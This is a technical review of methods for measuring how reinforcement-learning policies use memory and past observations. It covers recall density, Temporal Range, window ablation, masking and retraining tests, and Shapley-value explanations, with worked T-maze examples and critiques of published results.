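An early measure needs only recordings of what an agent saw and did. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, write $X_t$ for the current observation, $A_t$ for the current action, and $Z_t$ for the observation, action and reward of step $t$ together. They then estimate a series of mutual informations:

$$M_0=I(A_t;X_t),\quad M_1=I(A_t;Z_{t-1}\mid X_t),\quad M_2=I(A_t;Z_{t-2}\mid X_t,Z_{t-1}),\;\dots$$

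Each $M_i$ is the extra information that step $t-i$ gives about the current action once the steps after it are known. For a T-maze policy that follows the sign, $M_i$ at the junction is 1 bit for the step with the sign and 0 for every step in the corridor. Dann and colleagues prove that the sum of $M_1$, $M_2$ and so on cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of memory states an agent needs to carry out the policy. The T-maze policy therefore needs at least two memory states, whatever kind of network implements it.

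The researchers tried the method on DQN policies for 49 Atari games. These policies receive only the last four frames, so the limit of their memory was known. Using 10,000 recorded games per policy, they found that how much the policies used the three older frames differed sharply from one Atari game to another.

The estimates come from counting how often each combination of observations and actions occurs. If every history in the recordings is unique, looking one step further back adds nothing to the estimate, even if the policy depends on that step. Histories of images soon become unique as they get longer. The estimates are also misleading in the wide corridor where the agent walks on the side that the sign indicated. They attribute the whole bit to the agent's position and none to the sign, even if the policy remembers the sign and ignores the position.

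### Recall density

With access to the network itself, one can calculate how sensitive its output is to each past observation. Wang and colleagues, the designers of POPGym Arcade, extend gradient saliency from the current frame to all earlier ones by taking the gradient back through the memory model. At the last step $n$ of a recording, the network estimates a value $Q(H_n,a)$ for each action $a$. The sensitivity to an earlier observation $o_t$ is the size of the gradient, added up over all pixels and actions, and the recall density is that observation's share of the total:

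$$z_t=\sum_a\lVert\nabla_{o_t}Q(H_n,a)\rVert_1,\qquad \delta_t=\frac{z_t}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i}$$

For a policy that outputs action probabilities, $\pi(a\mid H_n)$ takes the place of $Q(H_n,a)$. Episodes differ in length, so the researchers replace the step number with the fraction of the episode that has passed, average over episodes, and plot the result in 16 bins. The last bin covers about 6 steps of a 100-step episode but more than 60 steps of a 1,000-step episode, so the plots show relative age, not a number of steps.

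The most surprising result is that every memory model spread a large part of its density over old frames even in the fully observed versions of the games, where the latest frame contains everything the agent needs. An efficient policy would put all its density on that frame. Even the LRU, which came closest to this ideal, spread a large part over old frames. The networks could have ignored the past, because they had a connection that bypasses the memory model. Wang and colleagues call the effect value smearing, because the estimate of the present value spreads credit over irrelevant history.

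They checked whether the training method was responsible for the smearing. Networks trained with PPO, which adjusts action probabilities directly, and DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, spread their sensitivity over old frames in a similar way. In a second check, they set the discount factor to 0 on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, so that the network had to predict only the immediate reward. The smearing remained, which suggests that the difficulty of predicting distant rewards does not cause it. This check is weaker if the game gives the same reward at every step until the pole falls, as CartPole usually does, because the correct prediction is then almost constant. Its true gradient is close to zero everywhere, and the map may show little more than leftover noise.

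Density can also be spread over the past even when each old frame matters little. Suppose that in a 200-step episode the network is 100 times less sensitive to each earlier frame than to the latest one. The 199 earlier frames together still account for 1.99/2.99, or about 67%, of the density. The LRU that smeared its values still played well under normal conditions, scoring 0.99 out of 1 on the easiest fully observed CartPole.

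The density of a policy that plays badly is even harder to interpret. The transformer also spread its density over old frames in fully observed games, but in several of them that density came from a network that never learned the task. It scored 0.20 on the easiest Battleship, compared with 0.69 for the LRU, and −0.49 on the medium version of Navigator, a treasure hunt on a grid, compared with 0.91 for the LRU.

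### What one bad frame does

If a policy is sensitive to old frames it doesn't need, a fault in one of them might change its behaviour much later. Wang and colleagues tested this with a contamination experiment. They recorded a trained policy's whole trajectory without noise, then added random noise to one frame and ran the network over the recording again. They compared its later values and preferred actions with the originals. All the other frames stayed the same, so only the noise could have caused a difference.

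The noise changed both the values and the preferred action. In some CartPole examples with the LRU, the preferred action was still different 50 and 100 steps after the noisy frame. A GRU trained by PPO and a linear transformer trained by DQN showed similar effects. Shuffling the early frames also contaminated the memory, and it has the advantage that each frame is one the game could draw.

A disturbance can affect an LRU for a long time because each component of its memory fades at a fixed rate. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, about 37% of the disturbance is left after 100 steps, whatever the later frames contain. A GRU's gates can keep or erase the disturbance depending on those frames.

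In the study's later CartPole experiments, a noisy frame also affected the ordinary transformer, although an early version of the study had suggested that such policies might be harder to contaminate because they should recover once the frame leaves their fixed window. Inside the window, the transformer has no built-in fading, and the noisy frame may produce a key that receives a large share of the attention at every step. If the network stores the activations of earlier steps, as many transformers do, a second layer can also pick up the disturbance from a later frame that was processed while the noisy frame was still in the window, so the effect can last for almost two windows. The linear transformer has no window. It adds each frame's contribution to a running total that never decays, though later frames dilute that contribution.

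The experiment is more direct evidence of use than recall density is, because it changes an input and observes the preferred action. But the size of the effect is hard to judge. Pixels run from 0 to 1, and the noise in the original experiment had a standard deviation of 1, so the frame was close to pure static, and no ordinary frame would disturb the memory in quite the same way. The recording was also fixed, so the agent never carried out its changed actions. In CartPole, a single wrong push may be harmless, or the error may grow as the agent enters unfamiliar positions, and only a live run could show which. Wang and colleagues originally described the experiment as a proof of concept.

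### Temporal Range

Recall density gives a whole curve. Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, reduce the curve to a single number of steps. They begin with the Jacobian $J_{s,t}$, the matrix of rates at which each entry of the output at step $s$ changes with each entry of the observation at an earlier step $t$. Its size $\lVert J_{s,t}\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In a window of $T$ steps, observation $t$ receives a weight equal to its average effect on all later outputs, and Temporal Range is the average distance from the end of the window under these weights:

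$$w_t=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{s=t+1}^{T}\lVert J_{s,t}\rVert,\qquad \hat\rho=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}w_t\,(T-t)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}w_t}$$

Multiplying all the outputs or all the inputs by a constant leaves $\hat\rho$ unchanged, because the constant cancels, so one can compare agents whose action scores differ in scale.

A task called Copy-$k$ provides a test with a known answer. At each step the agent must output the observation from exactly $k$ steps earlier, so a perfect policy looks back $k$ steps. If we differentiate only the last output, $y_T=Ux_{T-k}$, only the Jacobian for observation $T-k$ is nonzero. That observation gets all the weight and is $k$ steps from the end, so $\hat\rho=k$ exactly. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use this calculation to show that their measure is correct, but the calculation depends on setting all the outputs before the last one to zero.

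A real Copy-$k$ policy produces an output at every step, and the definition above averages over all of them. Each observation from 1 to $T-k$ then affects exactly one later output, so its weight is $\lVert U\rVert/(T-t)$. Multiplying by the distance $T-t$ gives $\lVert U\rVert$ every time, and the numerator is $(T-k)\lVert U\rVert$. The denominator is a sum of fractions:

$$\hat\rho=\frac{T-k}{\frac1k+\frac1{k+1}+\dots+\frac1{T-1}}$$

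For a window of 64 steps, a policy that looks back exactly one step ($k=1$) has a Temporal Range of $63/4.73$, or about 13.3.

The formula multiplies each weight by the distance from the observation to the end of the window, when it should use the distance from the observation to the output it affects. As a result, an observation near the start of the window counts as distant even if it influenced only the next action. Replacing $T-t$ with $s-t$ and averaging over all pairs would give exactly $k$ again. The paper also proves that its measure is the only one that satisfies a few simple rules, one of which is that a dependence on a single lag $k$ must score $k$. But the proof covers only a single final output, and the averaged form breaks that rule.

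The results in the paper use the averaged form. The listed settings include a 32-step window for the Jacobians, and with that window a perfect policy would score 7.7 on Copy-1, 11.5 on Copy-3, 13.9 on Copy-5 and 18.4 on Copy-10. An appendix supports this reading, because when the researchers use the largest Jacobian there instead of the average, the values for almost all tasks cluster around 16. They attribute this to the largest Jacobian tending to be similar across tasks, but the formula predicts values near 16 even without that explanation. With the largest Jacobian, a perfect Copy-1 policy gives equal weight to all 31 observations before the last, and the average of the distances from 1 to 31 is 16. The four networks scored between 15.5 and 16.0.

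### Temporal Range against window ablations

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked Temporal Range against behaviour using window ablation. At every step, they discarded the hidden state, rebuilt it from only the last $m$ observations, and had the policy act from the rebuilt state. They recorded the return for $m$ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Since the window includes the current observation, a Copy-$k$ policy needs $m$ to be at least $k+1$.

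The experiments used four memory models, each trained with PPO for 10 million steps. These were the GRU, the LSTM, Long Expressive Memory (LEM), which is a recurrent network designed to keep its gradients stable over long sequences, and LinOSS, a state-space model whose units oscillate. The table gives the Temporal Range in steps, with the window that produced the best return in brackets.

| Task | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
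|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 9.9 (4) | 1.9 (1) | 9.6 (1) | 12.4 (64) |
| CartPole, positions hidden | 12.5 (8) | 4.4 (8) | 13.7 (16) | 12.5 (16) |
| The same with added noise | 12.3 (16) | 9.8 (16) | 15.3 (16) | 14.2 (8) |
| Repeat First | 17.8 (1) | 3.7 (8) | 12.5 (16) | 21.2 (16) |
| Copy-1 | 10.6 (4) | 8.4 (2) | 12.3 (2) | 11.1 (4) |
| Copy-3 | 12.1 (16) | 7.9 (8) | 17.3 (4) | 13.3 (4) |
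| Copy-5 | 15.1 (8) | 10.5 (8) | 17.3 (8) | 14.7 (8) |
| Copy-10 | 16.6 (16) | 12.2 (16) | 15.9 (16) | 16.7 (16) |

Temporal Range generally rises as the task demands more memory. Hiding the positions in CartPole raised it for all four models, though only slightly for LinOSS, and every model scored higher on Copy-10 than on Copy-1. The measure is therefore somewhat useful for ranking tasks within one type of network.

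Most of the error in the number of steps on Copy-1 comes from the Temporal Range formula, which gives 7.7 even for a perfect policy. The GRU copied almost perfectly, with a return of 0.983, and its Temporal Range was 8.4. The researchers record this as an error of 7.4 steps, and attribute the larger errors of LEM and LinOSS to slowly changing components of their memory.

On ordinary CartPole, they take values near 10 as a sign that LEM and the LSTM rely on a longer history than the task requires. But if a policy's sensitivity to each lag is the same at every step, 7.7 is the lowest value the formula can produce in a 32-step window. Even a tiny sensitivity to the previous observation is enough to reach it, because the formula leaves out the effect of the current observation on the current action. A policy that gets 99.9% of its information from the current observation and the rest from the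 previous one scores the same as a policy that uses only the previous one. The GRU's 1.9 is below this minimum, so either its sensitivity varied a great deal within the window or the calculation differed from the published formula.

Window ablation comes much closer to the truth on the copying tasks. Among the windows tested, the smallest sufficient ones for Copy-1, Copy-3, Copy-5 and Copy-10 are 2, 4, 8 and 16, respectively. All four networks did best with exactly those windows on Copy-5 and Copy-10, and two of the four did on Copy-1 and Copy-3. However, some of these policies performed poorly even before ablation. The LSTM's normal return on Copy-1 was only 0.435, and none of the four networks exceeded 0.52 on Copy-10.

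The best window can also be misleading. In Repeat First, the agent has to recall a value from early in the episode, but LEM scored best with a window of one observation, which cannot contain that value. Its normal return on this task was 0.541, so it may not have learned to use the value at all. The LSTM's result is a bigger problem for Temporal Range, because the LSTM had a perfect return but a range of only 12.5. A policy that used only the first observation would have a range of 31 if the window started there. The early value may have been outside the window, or the LSTM may have stored it in a way that has little effect on the gradient.

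### When less history makes a good policy worse

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report that cutting a policy's history to a single observation lowers its return even in CartPole, where one observation nearly suffices. They think the likely cause is that the shortened history differs from the inputs the network was trained on. A policy trained with its full history has learned to use the previous observation as well as the current one, and it does badly when the previous one is removed. The drop in return then reflects how this network learned to act rather than what the task requires.

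The explanation fits LEM, which did best with four observations and averaged only 0.449 over the seven windows, but it doesn't fit all the networks. The GRU scored 1.000 with every window. The LSTM did best with one observation but averaged 0.744, so some longer windows must have hurt it. A longer window should include all the information in a shorter one, so the lower scores must come from how the network processes a memory rebuilt in this way.

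A second experiment tests whether engineers can use Temporal Range to decide how much history to keep. The researchers measured the range of a small LEM network with 128 units and trained a larger one with 512 on the same task. They then ran the larger network with a window one step longer than the small network's range, and again with a window half that long. Scores are normalised to between 0 and 1.

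| Task | Small network's range | Continuous memory | Full window | Half window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, positions hidden, noise | 12.3 | 0.474 | 0.953 | 0.637 |
| Copy-3 | 12.1 | 0.934 | 0.970 | 0.838 |
| Copy-10 | 16.6 | 0.561 | 0.979 | 0.052 |

The full windows worked well, and the researchers conclude that the range covers enough context, while half of it leaves out critical information. This must be right for Copy-10, because half the window is nine observations and the task needs eleven. But on Copy-3, half the window is seven observations and includes the one to be copied, so the lower score there cannot come from missing information.

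Oddly, the policies in the first and third rows scored about twice as well with a truncated history as with their own continuous memory. Old contents of the memory may interfere with new ones, as in the contamination experiment, and regular rebuilding may clear them out. The two conditions may also differ in more than memory, because the continuous scores come from the end of training, when PPO still samples actions at random from its probabilities. Until someone separates these causes, the comparison is poor evidence that the window preserves the policy's normal behavior.

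When a policy's gradients are unavailable, the researchers suggest training a small LEM network on the same task and measuring that network instead. This can suggest how much memory helps on the task, but it reveals little about how far back the original policy looks. On CartPole, the four networks had ranges from 1.9 to 12.4, even though they were trained with the same method.

### What the gradient misses

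Recall density and Temporal Range can both miss a memory that a policy depends on, and better averaging would not fix this. Take the one-unit T-maze memory $h_t=\tanh(x_t+2h_{t-1})$, which stays near 0.96 after a left sign. The gradient of $h_t$ with respect to the previous hidden state is $2(1-h_t^2)$, or about 0.17. The gradient with respect to the sign shrinks by this factor at every step, and after ten steps in the corridor it is about $2\times10^{-8}$. The latest observation, which is blank, has about 83% of the recall density. Among past observations, the average lag, calculated from the last output alone, is 1.2 steps. By either measure, the policy looks at almost nothing but the present, but its turn depends entirely on a sign it saw ten steps ago. The gradient is small because the unit is saturated, and saturation also makes the memory reliable, since small disturbances die out without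 changing the stored bit.

The gradient can also overstate an observation's influence. If an observation $x$ contributes $0.1\tanh(100x)$ to an action score, the gradient at $x=0$ is 10, but increasing $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.1 rather than 10. Such an observation could account for most of the recall density without ever mattering to the policy's decisions.

As with the saliency scores from blurred frames, a change that shifts every action's value equally can register without affecting the choice between them. Wang and colleagues therefore also report values relative to their average over the actions, which cancels such changes. But with two actions, a drop in the preferred one's lead from 0.5 to 0.4 would still register, even though the agent would act the same. Switching to action probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because recall density divides by the total. When a policy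 with two actions is 99.995% sure of its choice, all its probability gradients shrink by the same factor of about 0.00005, which the division cancels, so the plot looks the same as it would for an almost undecided policy.

A more direct measure would replace one past observation with a real one from another episode, $k$ steps before the decision, and count how often the preferred action changes:

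$$C_k=\Pr\big(\text{the preferred action changes when } o_{t-k} \text{ is replaced}\big)$$

At the junction of the T-maze, $C_k$ would be 0.5 for the step with the sign, because half the replacement signs point the other way, and 0 for every step in the corridor. These values would be the same for the saturated unit as for a memory with no saturation. But if the agent had seen the sign three times and followed the majority, replacing any one of them would change nothing, and $C_k$ would be 0 throughout. The experimenter would have to replace several observations together or shorten the window until it excluded all three signs.

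## When can hiding observations mislead about what a policy computes?

A partial-observability test hides, delays or corrupts part of what an agent observes and measures the effect on its return or actions. The return may fall because the altered input disrupts the policy, even if the policy did not rely on the hidden information. The return and actions may also stay the same when the policy normally uses the hidden part, because the same information reaches it by another route.

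### Inputs the policy has never met

An experimenter who hides an input from a trained policy must replace it with something, often a zero or a grey patch. The policy may never have received that replacement in training, as with a Sokoban channel set to zero.

Suppose a T-maze policy receives the sign $s$ (+1 for left, −1 for right) and the width of the corridor $d$, which always lies between 4.5 and 5.5 metres in training. It turns left when this score is positive:

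$$\ell=3s+(d-5)$$

The width shifts the score by at most 0.5, so the sign determines every turn. If the experimenter hides the width by setting $d$ to 0, the score is −2 after a left sign and −8 after a right sign. The agent then always turns right, and its return falls from 1 to 0.5, as it would if the experimenter hid the sign instead.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in an image classifier in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of the images in ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the images, but the original network could not use it in that form. Window ablation can also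 lower a policy's performance by presenting information in a form the policy cannot use, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect this happened to the policies that did worse at CartPole when given only the latest observation.

The usual remedy is to replace the hidden value with a plausible one, such as the value from another episode. In the example, substituting the width from another episode changes the score by at most 1, which is never enough to reverse the turn.

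An experimenter can choose a plausible replacement for a hidden observation in two ways, which can give opposite answers about whether the policy uses it. Suppose the wall colour matches the sign in every recorded episode, and the policy follows the sign and ignores the colour. If the replacement sign is drawn from all episodes, it points the other way half the time, and the policy's turn reverses. If it is drawn only from episodes with the same wall colour, it always matches the original, so the turn never changes. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes both options. Drawing from all episodes can produce combinations that never occur, such as a left sign with the wrong walls. Drawing from matching episodes avoids this, but it cannot distinguish an input the policy uses from one that is only correlated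 with it. Testing whether the policy uses the sign requires varying the sign independently of the colour.

A realistic frame can still be out of place in its sequence. Wang and colleagues disturbed their policies by shuffling early frames that were individually familiar. A useful control is therefore to swap in irrelevant frames from the same donor episode, such as a stretch of blank corridor, and check that the policy still makes the same turn.

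### Retraining without the input

Training a new policy without the input also avoids unfamiliar values, because the grey patch is present throughout training. Hooker and colleagues proposed "remove and retrain", which uses this approach to grade saliency methods. They replace the pixels that a method ranks highest with the image set's mean colour, train new networks on the altered images, and measure how far accuracy falls. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall steeply. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

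They also tested the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They deliberately ranked the features backwards, with the uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed features without retraining, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12 uninformative features.

Retraining, however, tests a different network from the one under study. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network. The argument is weaker for a single policy. New T-maze agents might earn 1 when trained with the sign and 0.5 without it, even if the existing policy stores the sign but always turns left. Retraining can also miss a policy's reliance on the sign. If the wall colour also indicates the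 goal, agents trained without the sign can learn to use the colour and earn 1, even if the original policy followed only the sign.

Retraining an RL agent also changes the data it learns from. If the maze allows it to turn back, an agent retrained without the sign may learn to try one arm and then walk to the other. Its return then reflects how much reward it loses by taking this detour. Beechey and colleagues decided against retraining to explain an existing agent. They note that learning may fail to converge under partial observability, and that the new policy may not resemble the old one, especially if the old one was not optimal.

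The mask itself can reveal information. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed area strongly affects the results. In a T-maze, signs pointing left might hang on the left wall and signs pointing right on the right wall. A grey patch over the sign would hide the arrow, but the patch's position would still reveal the correct direction, so a retrained agent could earn a reward of 1. Covering both positions in every episode prevents this. Rong and colleagues designed an evaluation method for images that reduces this kind of leak and needs no retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99%.

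Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a related problem in both methods. They hid half of each image in a set of bird photographs and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71% when they hid scattered pixels and 28% when they hid a single rectangle, although they placed both masks at random. They then tested blurred saliency maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it made retrained accuracy fall further, which counts as a better score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. With the method of Rong and colleagues, accuracy fell further in 78 of 81.

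The same could happen with hidden time steps. Hiding ten scattered frames leaves neighbouring frames that show nearly the same scene, while hiding ten consecutive frames can remove a whole event. A fair comparison therefore hides an equally long run of consecutive frames that are irrelevant.

### The same information twice

Suppose the T-maze shows the sign at each of the first two steps. The policy follows whichever copy it sees and guesses if it sees neither. Hiding either copy alone does not change the policy's average return, but hiding both lowers it by 0.5. An experimenter who hid one observation at a time would wrongly conclude that the policy does not use the sign.

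Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players, spread the loss over both copies. Let $v(C)$ be the return when the policy knows only the inputs in the set $C$. With $n$ inputs in the full set $F$, the credit for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

This is the amount that input $i$ adds when the inputs arrive one by one, averaged over every possible order. The first copy adds 0.5 if it arrives before the second and nothing if it arrives after, so its value is 0.25. The second copy gets 0.25 for the same reason. The values always add up to the full loss, which is 0.5 here, and an input that never adds anything gets zero.

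However, very different policies can have the same values. Suppose instead that the two signs are independent, and the goal is on the left if they match and on the right if they differ. The policy now needs both signs.

| Signs the policy can see | Return if the signs are copies | Return if the policy must compare them |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0.5 |
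| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of each sign** | **0.25** | **0.25** |

With only a few inputs, it is better to report all the returns, because they show whether the signs replace or complete each other.

Beechey and colleagues' SVERL framework, which adapts Shapley values to reinforcement learning, separates an agent's behaviour (its action probabilities), its outcomes (the return it gets) and predictions of those outcomes. Their example is a car that follows road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. At one junction it turns right, although the route to the left is equally long. The sign affects the car's behaviour there but not how far it travels. The distance on the sign can help an observer predict the length of the trip, even if the car ignores it. Their earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), showed that applying Shapley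 values to a value function explains only the prediction, not the agent's performance.

The difficult part is deciding what a policy would do with some of its inputs missing. Beechey and colleagues compare two versions of the car that both turn right when they can read the whole sign. One chooses at random unless it sees the direction. The other turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance, "10 miles". For the first car, the direction gets a credit of 0.5 and the distance gets none. For the second, each gets 0.25. The explanations differ only because the cars would behave differently if they saw only the distance, which never happens.

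SVERL settles this by averaging the original policy's action probabilities over all the states $S$ that match the known inputs $s_C$, weighted by how often the policy visits them:

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s_C)=\mathbb E\big[\pi(a\mid S)\;\big|\;S_C=s_C\big]$$

Beechey and colleagues prove that no other policy limited to these inputs is closer to the original in mean squared error, and the method needs neither a placeholder nor retraining. But it can give credit to an input the policy never reads. Suppose a T-maze policy reads only the first of two identical signs. If the first sign is hidden and the second points left, the first must point left too, so averaging over the matching cases gives a left turn. The second sign therefore gets a credit of 0.25. Drawing the hidden sign independently would instead give 0.5 to the first sign and 0 to the second. Those values better describe what the policy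 computes, but getting them requires showing the policy contradictory signs.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because each additional input doubles the number of sets. SVERL treats a policy as a function of the current state. For a policy with memory, each past observation would have to count as a separate input, and 50 of them form about $1.1\times10^{15}$ sets. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the exact calculation with two trained networks. One estimates the averaged action probabilities for any set of known inputs, and the other estimates the Shapley values directly. The first network receives placeholders for missing inputs, but it is trained with them throughout and so learns to treat them as such. They prove that perfectly trained networks of sufficient capacity would give the exact values, but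 imperfect networks add errors to the explanation.

### Memory stored in the world

An agent in a wide T-maze corridor can store the sign by walking along the matching side. Erasing its hidden state halfway, or ablating its window so that only the latest observation remains, would then not change its turn. An experimenter who overlooked this could conclude that the agent does not need to remember the sign.

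*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) gives a formal account of this kind of memory. An artifact is an observation that carries information about the past, such as a trail of breadcrumbs. The paper proves that artifacts reduce the amount of information an agent needs to represent its history. It measures the effect by comparing how much capacity agents need to reach the same performance with and without seeing the path they have left behind. It reports evidence of external memory in five settings. In each, the effect was unintentional, and leaving a visible path was enough to produce it.

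This comparison involves training agents under different conditions, so it shows what agents can learn to do with a path. To test one finished policy, an experimenter still has to move the agent to the other side of the corridor, for example by overriding its actions for a few steps. As a control, the experimenter can make the agent cross over and come back, which should leave its turn unchanged. If the policy keeps the sign in both its hidden state and its position, changing only one might have no effect, so the experimenter would have to change both together.

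### Poor learning that looks like missing information

When agents trained with less information do worse, most of the drop in performance can have a cause other than the missing information. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) gives an example. The agent observes and controls one quantity, $v$, and is penalized when $v$ is far from zero or when its own corrections are large. A second, unobserved quantity keeps disturbing $v$. The problem is simple enough to calculate the best policies exactly.

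| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Best possible controller | 0.1989 |
| Best policy that uses only the current $v$ | 0.2196 |
| Policy at which simple learning comes to rest | 0.2964 |

The best memoryless policy has a cost 10.4% higher than the ideal controller's. Learning converges to a policy whose cost is 35% higher than the best memoryless policy's. An experimenter who compared only the learned policy with the ideal controller would find a 49% gap and might attribute all of it to the hidden quantity.

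The extra loss comes from the critic, the part of the learner that estimates future costs. $v$ fluctuates for reasons that the critic cannot observe, and the critic attributes the fluctuations to $v$ itself. As a result, it overestimates how sharply future costs rise as $v$ moves away from zero. At the best policy, the curvature of its estimate is 16.7 instead of the correct 1.11. The learner therefore moves towards a policy that corrects $v$ about 15 times too strongly. This bias disappears if the critic can observe both quantities, even though the policy still observes only $v$.

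A longer look-ahead also helps. The simple learner counts one step of real costs and uses the critic's estimate for the rest. Raising a setting called $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1, makes it count more real costs before it uses the estimate. In Gözel's problem, the hidden quantity's influence fades over roughly one time unit. The look-ahead is about half a time unit at $\lambda=0.9$ and about four at $\lambda=0.99$. Gözel trained neural networks with PPO for ten million steps and gave some of them the last 32 observations, which are enough to estimate the hidden quantity. The table shows the median cost over five runs.

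| Look-ahead setting | Current observation only | Last 32 observations |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0.9$ | 0.3175 | 0.3165 |
| $\lambda=0.99$ | 0.2338 | 0.2265 |

The additional observations made little difference, while the longer look-ahead removed most of the excess cost. This does not show that memory is useless in general, because Gözel tested one family of environments and no recurrent networks, and an earlier version of the code did show a benefit from past observations. The calculation describes the average update, so it does not prove that real runs reach the resting point. Six runs that started at the best memoryless policy all moved away from it, but after 1.2 million steps they had covered only a small part of the distance to the resting point.

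Before attributing a policy's poor performance to missing information, one can check whether a good policy exists under the same restriction, for example by writing one by hand. One can also try a longer look-ahead, or give the critic the full state during training while still restricting the policy. Another check is to train agents with and without a memory model on a fully observed task. No information is missing there, so if the agents with memory do worse, the cause must lie in how they learn.

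### Having a memory and learning through it

Removing an agent's memory prevents it from using past observations, and also prevents training from adjusting the network according to how useful its stored information turned out to be. *When Does Backpropagating Through Policy Memory Matter?* (Li, Huang and Duan, 2026) separates these effects in a simulated four-rotor drone that had to follow a moving target position. The drone's policy was a small transformer that attended to all earlier steps of a 32-step episode. The simulator was differentiable, so training could trace an error back through the drone's movements as well as through the network.

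Li and colleagues built versions of the agent that stored and retrieved the same numbers but blocked part of the learning signal. At each step, the network computed its internal representation twice, using one copy immediately and storing the other for later steps. The researchers blocked gradients only in the stored copy, so versions with the same weights flew the same way and differed only in how training changed those weights. The table shows how much the tracking error rose, averaged over 16 random seeds.

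| Change | Drone observes its exact velocity | Velocity hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | −0.3% | +107% |
| Memory kept, but no learning signal through it | within 0.3% of zero | +34% |

The drone needed no memory when it could observe its velocity. With velocity hidden, it had to work out its velocity from past positions, and its error was 107% higher without memory. But part of the benefit of memory came from learning through it, since blocking the learning signal alone raised the error by a third. If an experimenter had only compared agents with and without memory, they would have attributed the whole increase to the missing information.

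The learning signal itself takes two routes. Suppose the policy stores $n=ws$, where $s$ is the drone's position and $w$ is a weight, and later chooses the action $a=un$. Changing $w$ affects that action in two ways:

$$\frac{da}{dw}=us+uw\frac{ds}{dw}$$

The term $us$ reflects a change in how the network stores a given position. The other term reflects the influence of $w$ on earlier actions, which moved the drone to that position. With velocity hidden, blocking the storage route raised the error by 26%, and blocking the route through earlier actions raised it by 15%. In a second set of 16 seeds, the increases were 20% and 19%, so it is uncertain which route has the larger effect. The increases also depend on when training stops. With noisy velocity readings, doubling the length of training changed the first from 14% to 22% and the second from 15% to 5.8%.

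Another version blocked gradients at every observation, including the current one. Its error rose by at least 51% on average in every velocity condition, even when the drone observed its exact velocity. A change in training alone can therefore cause a large increase in error, even when the agent has all the information it needs.

Gradient size was also a poor predictor of how much blocking a route would matter. With slightly noisy velocity readings, the gradient through the storage route was 1.74 times as large as the full gradient, which is possible because the routes partly cancel. Yet blocking the storage route did not increase the error. The study covers short tasks and small transformers, and the two routes behaved differently in a simulated aircraft, where blocking the route through earlier actions barely affected performance.

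### What each design can show

The table shows what a result supports before any further checks. "Restriction with a change to the hidden state" means keeping the cue out of view and replacing the hidden state with one from an episode that had the opposite cue.

| Design | If the return or action changes | If nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training new agents without the input | Agents of this kind do worse without it, because they lack information or learn badly | These agents can manage without it, but the original policy may still use it |
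| Masking the input of a trained policy | The policy uses the input, or the mask confuses it | The policy can do without this input while the others remain visible |
| Window ablation | The policy needs something older than the window, or the rebuilt memory confuses it | The window is enough for the same return, perhaps because the world stores the cue |
| Swapping in another episode's observation | The policy uses this observation, provided that irrelevant swaps have no effect | The policy does not respond to this observation alone, but it may have another copy |
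| Restriction with a change to the hidden state | The hidden state carries the cue to the action | The cue takes another route or has a second copy, or the policy does not use it |

It makes sense to start with the trained policy and leave retraining until last, because retraining produces new agents, and studying them cannot reveal what the old one computes. Suppose a GRU policy earns a reward of 1 in a T-maze with a corridor three cells wide. At the first step, a sign appears next to a lamp that is on or off at random.

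1. **Mask the inputs, singly and in pairs.** This is a cheap way to find candidates, and the pairs help to catch duplicates. Suppose that masking either the sign or the lamp lowers the return to 0.5.
2. **Swap in values from other episodes.** Changing the lamp never affects the turn, so the earlier fall came from the unfamiliar mask. Changing the sign reverses every turn, so the policy uses the sign.
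3. **Find the route.** Halfway down the corridor, replace the hidden state with one from an episode with the opposite sign, but leave the agent where it is. Suppose the turn stays the same. Then restore the original hidden state and steer the agent to the other side. If the turn now reverses, the agent's position carries the sign. If neither change has an effect, make both together.
4. **Shorten the window.** The policy still earns 1 with only its latest observation. On its own, this result might suggest that the task needs no memory. After the previous step, it is clear that the agent's position has taken over that job.
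5. **Train new agents.** Use a corridor one cell wide, so that position cannot store the sign, and train some agents with the sign and some without it. Returns of 1 and 0.5 would show that these agents can learn to keep the sign in their hidden state, and that nothing else in the maze reveals the goal.

If both groups in the last step earn 0.5, the sign may still be useful to an agent that learns better. Training the same agents in a corridor of two or three cells would help test this. If they succeed there, the problem is learning to remember the sign over a longer delay.
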